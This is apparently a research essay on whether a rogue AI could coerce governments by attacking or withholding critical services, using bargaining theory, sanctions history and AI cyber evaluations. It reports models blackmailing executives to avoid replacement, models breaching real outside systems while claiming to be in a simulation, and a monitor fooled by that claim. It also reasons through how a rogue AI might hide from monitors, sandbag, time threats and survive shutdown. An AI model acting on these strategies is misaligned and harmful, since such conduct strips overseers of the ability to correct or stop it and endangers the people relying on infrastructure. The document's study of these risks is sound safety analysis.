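Seven selected cases can illustrate this pattern but can't show how often cutting off supplies works. In larger studies of economic sanctions, the success rate depends heavily on the definition of success. Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott judged 40 of 115 cases successful, or 35%. Pape reexamined the same cases in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997) and accepted only five of the successes, about 4% of the total. He argued that in many of the others, force had decided the outcome or the target had never really conceded. Pape's rate is close to that in the cyber data, which supports Lonergan and Poznansky's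 view that coercion of any kind usually fails.

### Leverage wears out

Using a chokepoint also gives other countries a reason to find a way around it. Russia supplied about 45% of the European Union's imported gas in 2021 and about 15% in 2023. After a dispute with China in 2010, Japan cut its dependence on Chinese rare earths from about 90% to about 60% by investing in an Australian producer, recycling more and redesigning products. In July 2025 the US Defense Department bought a stake in the country's main rare-earth miner and guaranteed it a minimum price.

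Replacing a supplier can take far longer than repairing a computer network. Japan still bought more than half of its rare earths from China a decade after the dispute, and a new refinery takes years to build and needs workers who know the process. A state that controls such a supply may therefore keep its leverage for years, whereas leverage from a cyberattack may last only until the victim restores its systems from backups.

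## Would a rogue AI escape the limits that held human attackers back?

States have rarely won much by hacking each other, but the people who did the hacking worked under limits that might not apply to an AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026), a former head of cyber policy at the Pentagon, names three: a shortage of experts, difficulty predicting what an operation will do, and complicated classification rules. He thinks these limits are why cyberattacks have seldom had the broad, lasting effects that theorists expected. He argues that AI agents will change all three, but that their main effect will be to relieve the shortage of experts.

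### The shortage of experts

A serious attack on a large network has usually needed a team of specialists, and even a rich state has a limited number of these people. A government with enough people for one campaign might not have enough for 20 at once. An AI can run as many copies of itself as it has hardware for.

Hacking skills are also becoming much cheaper. RAND researchers first gave people hacking exercises and the chatbots of August 2025 to help them. Even participants with technical backgrounds almost never solved the harder exercises in eight hours, and the chatbots made no statistically significant difference. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents available in April 2026 solved each of the same exercises in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The person instructing the agents needed no knowledge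 of hacking.

Those exercises were fairly small. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds whole simulated company networks, and in April 2026 it reported that a model had got through one for the first time, though that network was small and weakly defended. By December, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models had beaten its hardest network, which had stronger security and no deliberate way in, in every run they completed. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the quickest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

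AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the newest model a head start. The missing safeguards matter little here, since a rogue AI might not have any. The lack of a security team matters more, because nobody in the simulation could respond to an alarm the way the French blood service's staff did.

Results were more mixed in tests on real software and hardware. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by the security company Irregular, Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the most difficult category.

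*Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS after the spring's advances, is more sceptical. It argues that AI has mostly made familiar attacks faster and cheaper, and that people still direct them. In one of its examples, a single person breached nine Mexican government agencies, using AI tools throughout but making the decisions at every stage. Some of this argument is now out of date, because the December results show models working without that direction. But attackers have changed more slowly than the models. In September, British officials had not yet seen a rise in attacks to match the new capabilities (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Two months later they reported "a marked rise", although the attackers were still exploiting familiar weaknesses (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven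 attacks*).

Readily available expertise would help a coercer mainly by letting it keep attacking. After the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, crews restored the power within about six hours. A human team would have had to prepare another attack while the defenders were still alert from the first, but an AI with enough computers could work on the next attack throughout the repair. That could delay restoration and so increase the AI's leverage. Defenders can use AI too, and Sperisen and colleagues point out that tests without defenders don't account for this. But a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thinks defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

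### Predicting the effects

A coercer needs to know roughly what an attack will do. Nobody will concede if it does too little, and an attack that does too much may destroy the service the coercer was going to offer to restore.

AI should help with the technical side of this, since it can study far more information about a system than a human team could. But much of the harm in earlier cases came from how people reacted, as with the panic buying after the Colonial shutdown. Microsoft's own engineers did not foresee what their July update would do in November, and an outsider would have been less likely to.

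AI models have also misjudged whether their targets were real. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models entered outside organisations' systems during security tests. Each model's task was to retrieve secret information from a machine in a fictional scenario. Each model was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

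| Model | What it did | What it made of its surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Put malicious software in a public library, where 15 outside systems installed it, and entered a security company's database | Kept stating that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was not |
| Internal research model | Entered the accounts of unrelated organisations | Decided it was in a replica of the whole internet, then realised its mistake and stopped |
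| Claude Opus 4.7 | Downloaded user data from a real company and deleted records | Knew that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in the same depth |

Opus 4.7 made its mistake partly because the real company had the same name as the fictional one. A rogue AI that confused two power companies could black out a region whose government had nothing the AI wanted.

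Better information doesn't always make a model behave better. Anthropic re-ran Mythos 5 from different points in the incident and edited what it could see. Making it clearer that the systems were real hardly changed what the model did, although the model more often acknowledged that it might be causing harm. It stopped only when the evidence that the systems were real was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%.

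None of these models was trying to coerce anybody. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide. The victims received no demands, so they could not have ended the intrusions by conceding. AISI's test had no victims. A reckless AI could therefore do a lot of harm without having any leverage.

### Secrecy rules

Classification slows government hackers because people with access to a network often can't tell the people planning a campaign about that access. A rogue AI wouldn't need to check security clearances or consult lawyers, so this limit would hardly apply to it.

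A rogue AI would still need secrecy, because its copies would have to coordinate without their developers or the owners of their servers noticing. A copy also might not know whether the others shared its aims. All four of Anthropic's incidents involved one copy working alone, so they provide no evidence about how well copies could coordinate secretly.

A rogue AI would also lack other tools that governments use to win concessions, such as diplomacy and sanctions. In the few cases where state hacking led to a concession, the attacker had used such tools too. If those tools contributed more than the hacking did, an AI that was much better at hacking than any state might still be worse at coercion.

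Bureaucracy also stops rash attacks. Without it, an AI's threats might be easier to believe, for the same reason that automating nuclear weapons could make nuclear threats more credible. That would raise p in the decision rule from the first section. But it is also harder to trust that an attacker will stop if nobody can restrain it, so q would be higher too, and the rule depends on the difference between p and q.

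AI tools may worsen the old problem of proving who caused an attack. CSIS expects attribution to get harder because AI-written code and messages lack the habits that investigators use to identify people. This helps spies and thieves, but a rogue AI would have more trouble proving that it had caused an outage, especially if criminals were pretending to be rogue AIs.

### Why not make a deal?

Fighting destroys things that both sides could have shared, so in principle there should always be a deal that both prefer to fighting. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why states still go to war. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies Fearon's answer to AI systems with roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with people's.

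Suppose an AI and a government are in dispute over some resources, worth 1 in total. Let w be the AI's chance of winning a fight, and d the share of the resources that the fight would destroy. By fighting, the AI can expect w × (1 − d) and the government (1 − w) × (1 − d). Together they expect only 1 − d, which leaves d to divide between them if they make a deal. Both gain from any deal that gives the AI a share between

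w × (1 − d) and w × (1 − d) + d.

If each side has an even chance of winning and a fight would destroy 20% of what is at stake, both would do better with any deal that gave the AI between 40% and 60%.

If a hostage situation turned into a fight, people would refuse the demand and try to shut the AI down while it did as much harm as it could. That would be very destructive, so there should be many deals that both sides would prefer to fighting. Goldstein argues that they might still fail to reach one, because they could disagree about who would win or be unable to trust each other to keep the deal.

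**Disagreement about who would win.** Suppose the AI puts its own chance at 80%, while people think it is 50%. If a fight would destroy 20%, the AI wants at least 64% of the resources and people want at least 40%. These add up to 104%, so no deal can satisfy both. In general, a deal is possible only if

the AI's estimate − people's estimate ≤ d / (1 − d).

The right-hand side is 25 percentage points when a fight would destroy 20% of everything, and 100 points when it would destroy half. At 100 points, some deal is possible no matter how much the two sides disagree.

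Goldstein gives many reasons to expect large disagreements about who would win. Nobody has fought such a conflict before, and test scores don't translate into a chance of winning one. An AI's reasoning is hard to inspect, and the AI may analyse the same information differently from humans. Some people may refuse to believe that software could be an opponent, and so put their chance of winning at 100%. Both sides also have a reason to bluff.

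Two tests of GPT-6 Astra would give a government different impressions of what a similar system could do to it. The model beat AISI's hardest network in every completed run but solved none of Irregular's most difficult challenges.

**Shifts in power.** A deal may also fail because one side is growing stronger and will be able to demand better terms later. AI systems tend to improve with more data and computing power, sometimes suddenly, and they may help improve themselves. People would therefore have to consider whether an AI that made a deal today would still keep it next year.

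Suppose the resources are worth 1 in each of two years. The AI has a 20% chance of winning a fight this year but will have a 70% chance next year. The winner of a fight this year keeps everything for both years, less the 20% that the fight destroys, so people who fight now can expect 0.8 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.28. If they make a deal instead, they can get at most 1 this year. Next year the AI could limit them to what they would expect from fighting then, which is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The total is 1.24, so people do better to fight now even if the AI gives up everything this year. To make a deal better for people than fighting, the AI would have to find some way to limit its own future power, because it has nothing more to offer this year.

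With these numbers, people would accept a deal if they expected the AI's chance next year to stay below 65%. Fearon's later work similarly suggests that gradual shifts are easier to handle through bargaining than sudden ones.

Some concessions themselves shift bargaining power. An AI would be stronger in the next dispute if it won the right to improve itself, and weaker if it accepted an off switch. Goldstein thinks compromise on either is unusually hard because even a partial concession changes what each side can demand later. Extra servers are a similar concession, and they are among the things a rogue AI would be most likely to ask for.

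### Could either side believe the other's promises?

A rogue AI would find it even harder than a state to convince its targets that it would keep its promises, because nobody could be sure that one copy's promise would bind the others.

People may be able to read an AI's reasoning, which they can't do with a human blackmailer, but Anthropic's experience with its own models suggests that this may not reliably reveal the AI's intentions. In July 2026 the company said, based on the models' written reasoning, that they had apparently attacked real targets because they thought the targets were simulated. By September it had concluded that the reasoning was biased towards carrying on with the task, and that the company should not have relied so heavily on the models' own account. Anthropic had complete transcripts and could study the models' internal activity. A government would have much less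 evidence unless the AI handed over its weights for testing, which would also help people find ways to defeat it.

The AI would have just as much reason to doubt people. A government that had promised not to shut it down would want to break that promise as soon as the power was back. No court would enforce it, the next government might not feel bound by it, and other countries would never have agreed to it. Many voters would see nothing wrong with lying to a machine that had threatened them.

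An AI that understood this would prefer concessions that people couldn't take back, such as computers somewhere people couldn't reach, but those are the concessions people have the strongest reason to refuse.

Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* suggests dividing a large bargain into many small ones, so that neither side has to trust the other with much. An AI could, for example, restore one service for each week that people left it running. This might work at first, but the AI would lose some leverage with every service it restored, and people could use the time to repair the others themselves. The AI would therefore have reason to keep at least one service down permanently, and people would never get back everything they had bargained for.

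Deterrence needs less trust, so a standing threat of "leave me alone or else" could last for a while, as long as neither side thought the other would gain an advantage by waiting.

### What does an AI have to lose?

States often limit their wars because each has cities and civilians that the other could attack. Goldstein points out that an AI may have neither, so people could not threaten to retaliate in kind. Without that symmetry, the two sides might also lack what Schelling called focal points. These are obvious stopping places, such as a river or a ban on poison gas, that enemies can recognise without discussing them.

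Goldstein uses a simple game to show why this matters. If both sides hold back, each gets 0.4, and if both fight without limits, each gets 0.1. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. A side therefore does better by holding back only if it is more than 50% confident that the other will too. A government that had watched an AI cut off payments might not be that confident that the AI would leave hospitals alone.

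One of Goldstein's proposals is to give AI systems a territory, perhaps in Antarctica, so that both sides would have borders to respect. The territory would also be something people could threaten.

However, an AI needs electricity, chips and a network connection for as long as it runs. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, observe that a rogue drone soon runs out of fuel and ammunition, whereas software can copy itself and attack without either. That is true of a single attack, but an AI that kept running on 10,000 advanced chips would, as a rough estimate, draw about as much power as 10,000 American homes. The chips wear out or become obsolete within several years, and replacing them takes factories, mines and skilled workers in many countries.

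An AI could reduce this exposure by running a few copies on ordinary machines in many places. Those copies would be hard to find, but they would have much less computing power for planning and carrying out attacks. Gathering more hardware in one place would make the AI more capable but would also give people a target. Karnofsky's AI headquarters would be a way to avoid this tradeoff.

An AI's dependence on infrastructure weakens its largest threats most. If it threatened to shut down the world's electricity, people could reasonably reply that it would be killing itself. But an AI running in one country could carry out a threat against another with little immediate harm to itself. And to dismiss the threat to the world's electricity, people would have to be confident that the AI wanted to survive and had no copy running on a data centre's own generators.

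People would face a similar problem in cutting off the AI's supplies. Data centres share power lines and networks with homes and hospitals, and some are in the middle of cities. A government might have to cause part of the threatened outage itself to prevent the rest. The balance of leverage would therefore depend partly on how well it could shut down only the machines running the AI.

### Threatening or hiding

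A rogue AI that makes a threat reveals that it exists. People may then search for it, disconnect machines they would otherwise have left running, and cooperate with countries they normally distrust. An AI that stayed quiet would avoid this and could keep gathering money, computers and access.

A rogue AI could plausibly stay hidden for at least some time. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026, and the company identified it only after finding more transcripts in August, even though the model had not tried to conceal anything. Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. One kind, which checks a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed Mythos 5's behaviour because the monitor also accepted the model's claims to be in a simulation. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen,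 reliably caught the same behaviour.

Whether hiding is the better choice depends on how likely discovery is. Suppose an AI cares only about surviving for a year, and that each month in hiding carries a 3% risk that people will find it and shut it down. Its chance of lasting the year is 0.97^12, or about 69%. A public threat seems unlikely to offer better odds. If the monthly risk were 20%, its chance would be only about 7%, and the AI would have little to lose by making threats.

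Whether a rogue AI makes threats also depends on how it expects its power to change. It gains by waiting if it is growing stronger, but if it expects better monitoring or replacement by a newer model, it has a reason to act early, like a declining state that attacks before its rival becomes too strong. Threats therefore seem most likely from an AI that people have already discovered or are about to replace, and their decision to shut it down might prompt the threat.

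An AI also has options between hiding and announcing itself. It could pose as an ordinary ransomware gang and ask only for money, or make itself so useful that nobody wanted to switch it off. It could also threaten one person in private and hope they kept quiet.

### If the AI doesn't need a deal

A much more capable AI might have no reason to bargain, as noted in the first section. Goldstein agrees and limits his argument to a wide middle range of AI power.

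The bargaining model leads to the same conclusion. Suppose the AI has a 99% chance of winning a fight that would destroy only 1% of the resources. People could then expect about 1% of the resources from fighting, and a deal could add at most another 1%. The AI would gain almost nothing from negotiating, and people would have almost nothing to offer or withhold.

This argument is persuasive for an AI that can do everything people do. But an AI could outthink every government and still need human technicians, miners and chip makers for years. How long it would need them depends on progress in robotics and manufacturing at least as much as on intelligence.

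During that period, the AI would have reasons both to bargain and to wait. If it expected to become independent of people within five years, starting a dangerous confrontation in the second year would make little sense unless it feared being shut down first. The prospect of a very capable AI therefore makes hostage-taking less likely both before and after the AI becomes independent, but increases the overall danger.

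### The blackmail experiments

The best-known evidence that AI systems will make threats comes from *Agentic Misalignment*, which Anthropic published in June 2025. Its researchers put AI models in charge of email at a fictional company and gave them a goal, such as promoting American industry. The model read emails showing that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. In the main version, the company's new direction also conflicted with the model's goal.

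The researchers tested 16 models from several companies. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Many models used it even when they faced replacement but no conflict over goals. When the researchers removed both pressures, blackmail almost disappeared. Instructions not to harm people or misuse personal information made it less common but did not stop it.

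These rates are weak evidence of how often a model would blackmail someone in ordinary use. The researchers arranged the emails so that the secret was easy to find and the model had few other ways to avoid replacement. Anthropic had earlier reported that Claude Opus 4 preferred milder methods, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers, when they were available.

The models may also have noticed that the situation was contrived. In one version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in about 7% of those where it concluded it was a test. This suggests that the model was not simply playing along with an obvious exercise, but what it wrote may not have matched what drove its behaviour. The Mythos 5 incident is a good reason to be cautious about assuming that it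 did.

Anthropic reported that Claude models released from the autumn of 2025 rarely or never used blackmail in this kind of test. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain, because the newer models also recognised tests more often. When researchers suppressed some of Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity associated with suspecting a test, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

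The experiments measured whether a model would make a threat, but not whether the threat would work, because the executive was fictional. A real executive might give in, but he might also confess to his wife or forward the message to the company's security team, who could switch the model off within minutes. The threat would also give the company a much stronger reason to replace the model.

Blackmail also becomes riskier as the number of victims grows. If an AI had to blackmail ten officials to change a national policy, and each was 90% likely to keep quiet, the chance that none of them told anyone would be only about 35%.

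## Which dependencies would give a rogue AI real bargaining power?

A rogue AI could try to control a service that all officials need, instead of blackmailing them one at a time. Its leverage would depend on the service, and past cases suggest five questions to ask.

### Five tests

| Test | A strong position | A weak position |
|---|---|---|
| Does serious harm come before restoration? | Many healthcare providers could not get paid long before Change Healthcare recovered | Spain and Portugal had power back within a day |
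| Is there a fallback? | ZTE could not replace American chips | Irish shoppers paid by cheque while the banks were shut |
| Can the controller keep the harm going? | China could go on refusing export licences | French supermarkets were restocking within two days |
| Can it credibly stop the harm? | American officials could lift the ban on ZTE | NotPetya's makers had no key to sell |
| Can it survive the response? | The United States had no way to take over China's licensing office | Police seized LockBit's systems |

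The Iberian blackout was an accident, and the Irish banks closed because of a dispute with their own staff, so those cases show only how little leverage an outside coercer would have had. The tests also come from the same cases that illustrate them, so their good fit with those cases doesn't prove they would predict the next one.

The answers feed into the decision rule from the first section. Buffers, fallbacks and repair time largely determine H, the full harm. An AI that can keep the harm going raises both H and p, the chance of harm after a refusal. If it can credibly stop, that lowers q, the chance of harm after a concession. If the AI might not survive the response, p is lower and q is higher, because people may shut it down before it can carry out a threat or keep a promise.

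An AI could win a small concession without passing every test, but winning a large one probably requires passing all five. If it had an even chance of passing each test and the tests were independent, it would pass all five about 3% of the time. They probably aren't independent, because an AI that could keep attacking throughout a repair would also tend to be good at surviving. But destroying equipment is often the surest way to prolong an outage, and an AI that has done this can't offer to end the outage.

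### Electricity, payments, communications and cloud services

Britain's government requires the electricity system operator to be able, by the end of 2026, to restore 60% of demand in every region within 24 hours of a complete shutdown, and all demand within five days. If the operator can do this, and an AI merely switched the power off, it would usually be back before most people were in danger, although people who depend on medical devices could die much sooner. The AI could delay recovery by damaging equipment, but then it would have trouble offering to restore the power. The British standard is still a target, and no real nationwide shutdown has tested it.

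Payment failures can last longer. In June 2012 a failed software upgrade at the Royal Bank of Scotland group disrupted services for more than 6.5 million British customers, some of them for several weeks, according to the Financial Conduct Authority. Some people could not pay their mortgages on time, and some employers could not pay their staff. But other banks were working normally, and customers could borrow or use cash. People therefore usually have a fallback when payments are attacked, though this becomes less certain as cash use declines.

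An AI that altered bank records might keep payments stopped for longer, but it would struggle to credibly promise to end the harm, because banks would have to check the records even if it said it had restored every balance. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee expects banks to recover from a cyberattack in time to make payments on the day they are due, but accepts that rushing to meet this deadline could do more damage if the records might be wrong.

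On July 8, 2022, the mobile and internet networks of the Canadian telecoms company Rogers failed, leaving more than 12 million customers without service for about a day. An independent assessment for Canada's telecoms regulator found that Rogers' staff had struggled to coordinate the repair because they relied on the failed network to talk to one another. Customers of other carriers could still make calls, but debit payments failed across the country because the payment network depended on Rogers.

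A rogue AI that disrupted communications usually couldn't keep the harm going or survive the response. Engineers can visit equipment in person and reset it, and the AI itself needs working networks to reach its copies and deliver its demands. Iran's government kept most people off the global internet for 86 days, but it had the legal authority to order network operators to comply. An outsider would have to keep overcoming engineers' efforts to restore service.

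Many organisations rent computers from cloud companies instead of owning them, and can't easily switch providers. In 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found that two companies each had 30 to 40% of the country's spending on these services, and that fewer than 1% of customers switched each year. That November, the European Union's financial supervisors named 19 technology providers as critical to the financial sector. Even a well-run organisation may therefore have no quick fallback if a shared cloud service fails.

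However, the cloud company has physical control of its machines and can disconnect an intruder. Its large outages have mostly lasted hours. *Signals in the Noise* describes a 13-hour outage in December 2025, which happened when an Amazon coding agent assigned a routine bug fix decided to delete and rebuild a live system. Amazon blamed the permissions a person had given the tool. A rogue AI would also be attacking its own supply of computing power, since the most advanced AI systems run through a small number of cloud providers. According to *Signals in the Noise*, traffic to those providers is the most reliable place to look for an AI that has escaped control.

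In all four kinds of service, an attacker's leverage usually runs out because people can repair the service without the attacker's help. Officials wrote these standards with accidents, criminals and hostile states in mind, so an AI that could attack without tiring might do better than they assume, though crews would still be repairing the damage.

### When the AI does the work

Ordinary outages are a much poorer guide to reliance on AI itself. Suppose an insurer uses AI agents to process its claims, and they refuse to continue unless they get a concession. The agents didn't have to break in, because the insurer gave them access, and there is no damage to repair. The insurer can switch them off, but it would still have nobody to process the claims.

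This is closer to a strike than to an attack, and the threat is unusually easy to believe. An insurer that refused the demand would probably stop trusting the agents and switch them off, so it would lose their work even if they had been bluffing, which puts p in the decision rule close to 1. Conceding could restore the work within minutes, which few attackers can offer. But assurance is still a problem, because the agents could stop again next week and the insurer would be just as dependent on them.

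The amount of work lost depends on three things. Let a be the share of the work that AI does, r the share of that work that other people or systems can take over at once, and R the number of days needed to replace the rest. Measured in days of the organisation's normal output,

lost work = a × (1 − r) × R.

Suppose an AI does 30% of an insurer's work and then withholds it. If a rival model can take over half of that work immediately and replacing the rest takes 20 days, the insurer loses three days' output. If the AI instead does 90% of the work, substitutes can take over only a tenth of that immediately, and hiring and training people to do the rest takes 200 days, the insurer loses 162 days' output, which is 54 times as much even though the AI does only three times as much of the work.

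Most customers of an AI company could not grant what a rogue AI would probably demand. An insurer, for example, can't stop the developer from retraining the model. The AI would have to rely on customers' losses to put pressure on the developer or the government. But the developer could offer customers an older version of the model, and they would then lose only the newer version's additional abilities.

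An AI could also secretly work slowly or badly. This might be harder to catch, but it wouldn't coerce anyone until they knew the AI's demands. An unexplained drop in quality might just make them switch to a competitor.

### How reliance could build up

*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, is an early account of this kind of dependence. Christiano thinks training could produce systems that seek influence, because doing well in training would help such systems gain it. He finds this very plausible but doesn't know how often it would happen. At first, these systems would gain influence mostly by being useful and looking harmless.

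Small failures would happen along the way. For instance, an automated company might take its customers' money and disappear. People would understand the general danger but find it hard to measure and expensive to reduce. If they were good at fixing small failures, they might never see a medium-sized failure that would persuade them to do more.

Eventually, people might depend on AI so much that they could not recover if many automated systems failed together. The influence-seeking systems would then have less reason to behave, since they would care more about who had influence after a catastrophe than about staying on good terms with people before it. Christiano expects the breakdown would probably come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when recovery was already difficult.

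Christiano's systems make no demands. But AI would have the most leverage once people can't recover without it, and an AI that still needed human technicians might choose to bargain instead. *What failure looks like* also describes a quieter ending, in which military leaders give an order, their automated forces do not carry it out, and the leaders' attempt to respond fails for the same reason.

On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano distinguished two obstacles to undoing such a change. People might have no other way of getting the work done, and the AI systems might be able to stop people from trying to undo it. These match the tests for a fallback and for surviving the response. A country could face only the first obstacle if it had full legal and physical control of its AI systems but no acceptable way to do without them.

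Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control without any AI seeking power. In their account, elections and consumer choice help explain why governments and companies treat people reasonably well today, but these institutions also need people. About 60% of American national income goes to labour, and governments depend on taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Workers can strike, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

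People hold leverage over their institutions because they can withhold work. If AI does the work instead, they lose that leverage whether or not the AI gains any. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded by oil revenue, which have less need to listen to their citizens. Taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income would prevent poverty, but citizens would then depend on the state much more than it depended on them.

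Competition makes such a change hard to refuse. A firm that insists on human review of every decision may lose to one that doesn't, and governments face similar pressure from rival countries. People would also invest less in skills they expect AI to take over. Fallbacks could disappear before the AI is good enough to replace them, because students stop training for a profession years before its last members retire. Figures on current AI use would not measure this loss of skills.

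The critique *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such accounts all assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence. This is a weakness because AI development depends on the economy it would disrupt. If mass unemployment caused a political crisis or a collapse in investment, progress might slow while many people still had their skills. But the assumption matters less for a hostage situation, because a country could become dangerously dependent on AI that had stopped improving.

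### Reliance in fictional scenarios

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, imagines the change happening quickly. By autumn 2027, a model called Agent-4 does most of the research at a leading American AI company and also runs its cybersecurity. Researchers find signs that it is working against them and want to go back to the previous model, but a Chinese competitor is only two months behind, and a committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

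In the AI 2027 scenario, nobody threatens the committee, but its members fear what they would lose by stopping, and that fear affects them much as a threat would. Agent-4's successor then becomes an adviser to most senior officials, and losing access to it would feel "as disabling as having to work without a laptop". It could attempt a coup in late 2027, but it waits because people could probably still switch it off. It gets nearly everything it wants by being helpful, perhaps with occasional blackmail when it is sure nobody will find out.

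A sequel, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, supposes instead that several American companies have models of similar ability. When officials conclude that Agent-4 is probably misaligned, the president orders it shut down. The United States and China can both do without Agent-4 because each has another model. Many other countries lack one, so Agent-4 offers to work for them. To give them an alternative, the American government sets aside 15% of the country's AI computing power for governments that accept inspections. More than a dozen refuse and use Agent-4.

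The same scenario also describes what happens when most AI is turned off. Under an arms-control treaty, governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power for several months. Customers had been using only 13% of the original total, so the 10% still running could in principle cover about three-quarters of their normal use. The economy is still "in disarray", as AI companies limit how much each customer can use and withdraw their most expensive models. Some people fear a complete collapse and want to leave the treaty.

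These stories don't show that any of this will happen, but they do show why forecasters who worry about AI takeover give reliance such a large role. In *AI 2027*, the AI never needs to threaten a whole society. In the sequel, the misaligned AIs win a large bargain by making threats, but mainly with weapons that governments and terrorists have helped them acquire. Withholding work gives Agent-4 a way into those governments, but it isn't what finally makes the Americans negotiate.

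### How much do people rely on AI now?

About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures reported by Fortune in December 2026. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. Gallup found that 16% of American employees used AI at work every day in the third quarter of the year. Many of these users could probably manage without it. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, only 37% of companies said AI had affected their operating profit, the same share as before.

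Software developers rely on AI more. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had told its staff to double their output with AI, and found that the number of code changes each developer proposed did double. But another 2026 study, by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% and software releases by only 30%.

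Based on those figures, if AI disappeared and developers went back to working as they did before, coding activity would fall by up to 64% but releases by only about 23%. People would therefore lose less without AI than the amount of code it writes suggests. The estimate assumes that developers could still do the work themselves, which may not remain true. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano suggests that people may stop understanding the fields in which AI operates, and that deploying AI in new fields may itself be automated.

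### What happens when an AI service goes down?

OpenAI's services failed for about three and a half hours on November 21, 2026, after routine maintenance broke the system that checks users' identities. At the worst point, 75% of requests failed, both in ChatGPT and in the service that other companies build on (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI's 3.5-Hour Outage Failed 75% of ChatGPT Requests*). Because it was a Saturday, the outage probably disrupted less work than it would have on a weekday. Another fault followed on Tuesday, December 1. OpenAI had a fix in place within about 45 minutes, though the service was not yet back to normal (Schenck, 2026, *OpenAI confirms ChatGPT service disruption. Here's what's happening*).

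Outages this short are a mild test of dependence. An office worker can wait until the evening or ask another company's chatbot the same question. A firm that has built agents into its systems would have more trouble switching, because it would have to give the new model access, adjust its instructions and check it for new mistakes. Nobody seems to have measured how many customers switched during the November outage, or how much work they lost.

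Switching providers may also be hardest when people need it most. *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down in confirmed outages* (Schoon, 2026) reported that the three services, which belong to different companies, all had outages on September 3, 2026. *Vibe coders faced with frontier AI outage* (Lyon, 2026) reported that users complained about Google's Gemini too. The services might have shared a supplier that failed, users leaving one service might have overloaded the next, or the timing might have been a coincidence. A customer who had paid for a backup from a second company might have found it down too.

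A longer interruption came in 2023, when OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after the privacy regulator objected to it. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries. In a first version of the study, covering more than 8,000 people, Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. More people also started using tools that bypass internet blocks.

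A later version of the Italian study, with more than 36,000 people, found instead that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better work without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. Together, the two versions suggest that people adapted within days, but the reported early halving of output is unreliable. The chatbot of 2023 also did far less of a programmer's job than the agents of 2026, and people who had programmed without it a few months earlier had little to relearn.

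### Relying on AI for defence and repair

Losing AI would do more damage if people needed it to fix other things. Suppose a service can be down for four days before anyone is harmed, and engineers can repair it in three days with AI or six days without it. Losing AI would then turn a harmless outage into one that causes two days of harm. An AI that refused to help during an ordinary accident could therefore gain leverage from a failure it did not cause.

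Rogers' engineers had a simpler version of this problem in 2022, when they needed the network to repair it. A company whose AI finds faults, writes fixes and tests them could similarly need the AI to repair its systems, particularly if its staff no longer knew those systems well.

Defending against a rogue AI may also require people to ask one AI whether another is safe. Christiano argues that if AI systems become more sophisticated than people, the defences against them must also be automated, and those defences could develop the same desire for influence. In the *AI 2027* scenario, older models monitor the newest one, but most are too weak to understand it and the best of them sides with it. In a milder, real case, an Anthropic monitor accepted Mythos 5's claim to be in a simulation, though nothing suggests that the monitor was trying to help Mythos 5.

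People may also check an AI's work less as it proves useful. *Signals in the Noise* reports that operators review its work less critically, lose track of what it has done and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to give up. They might then be slow to notice if the AI refused to cooperate, and unsure which of its past decisions to reverse.

### Would many copies refuse together?

A strike by one agent would be a nuisance, but the threat becomes serious if every copy of a popular model stops work at about the same time in hospitals, banks and government offices. Copies have the same weights, so whatever makes one refuse could easily make the others refuse too. *AI 2027* describes its AI as a collective with far fewer internal factions than any human organisation. In its scenario, individual copies don't mind being shut down, but the collective tries to preserve itself.

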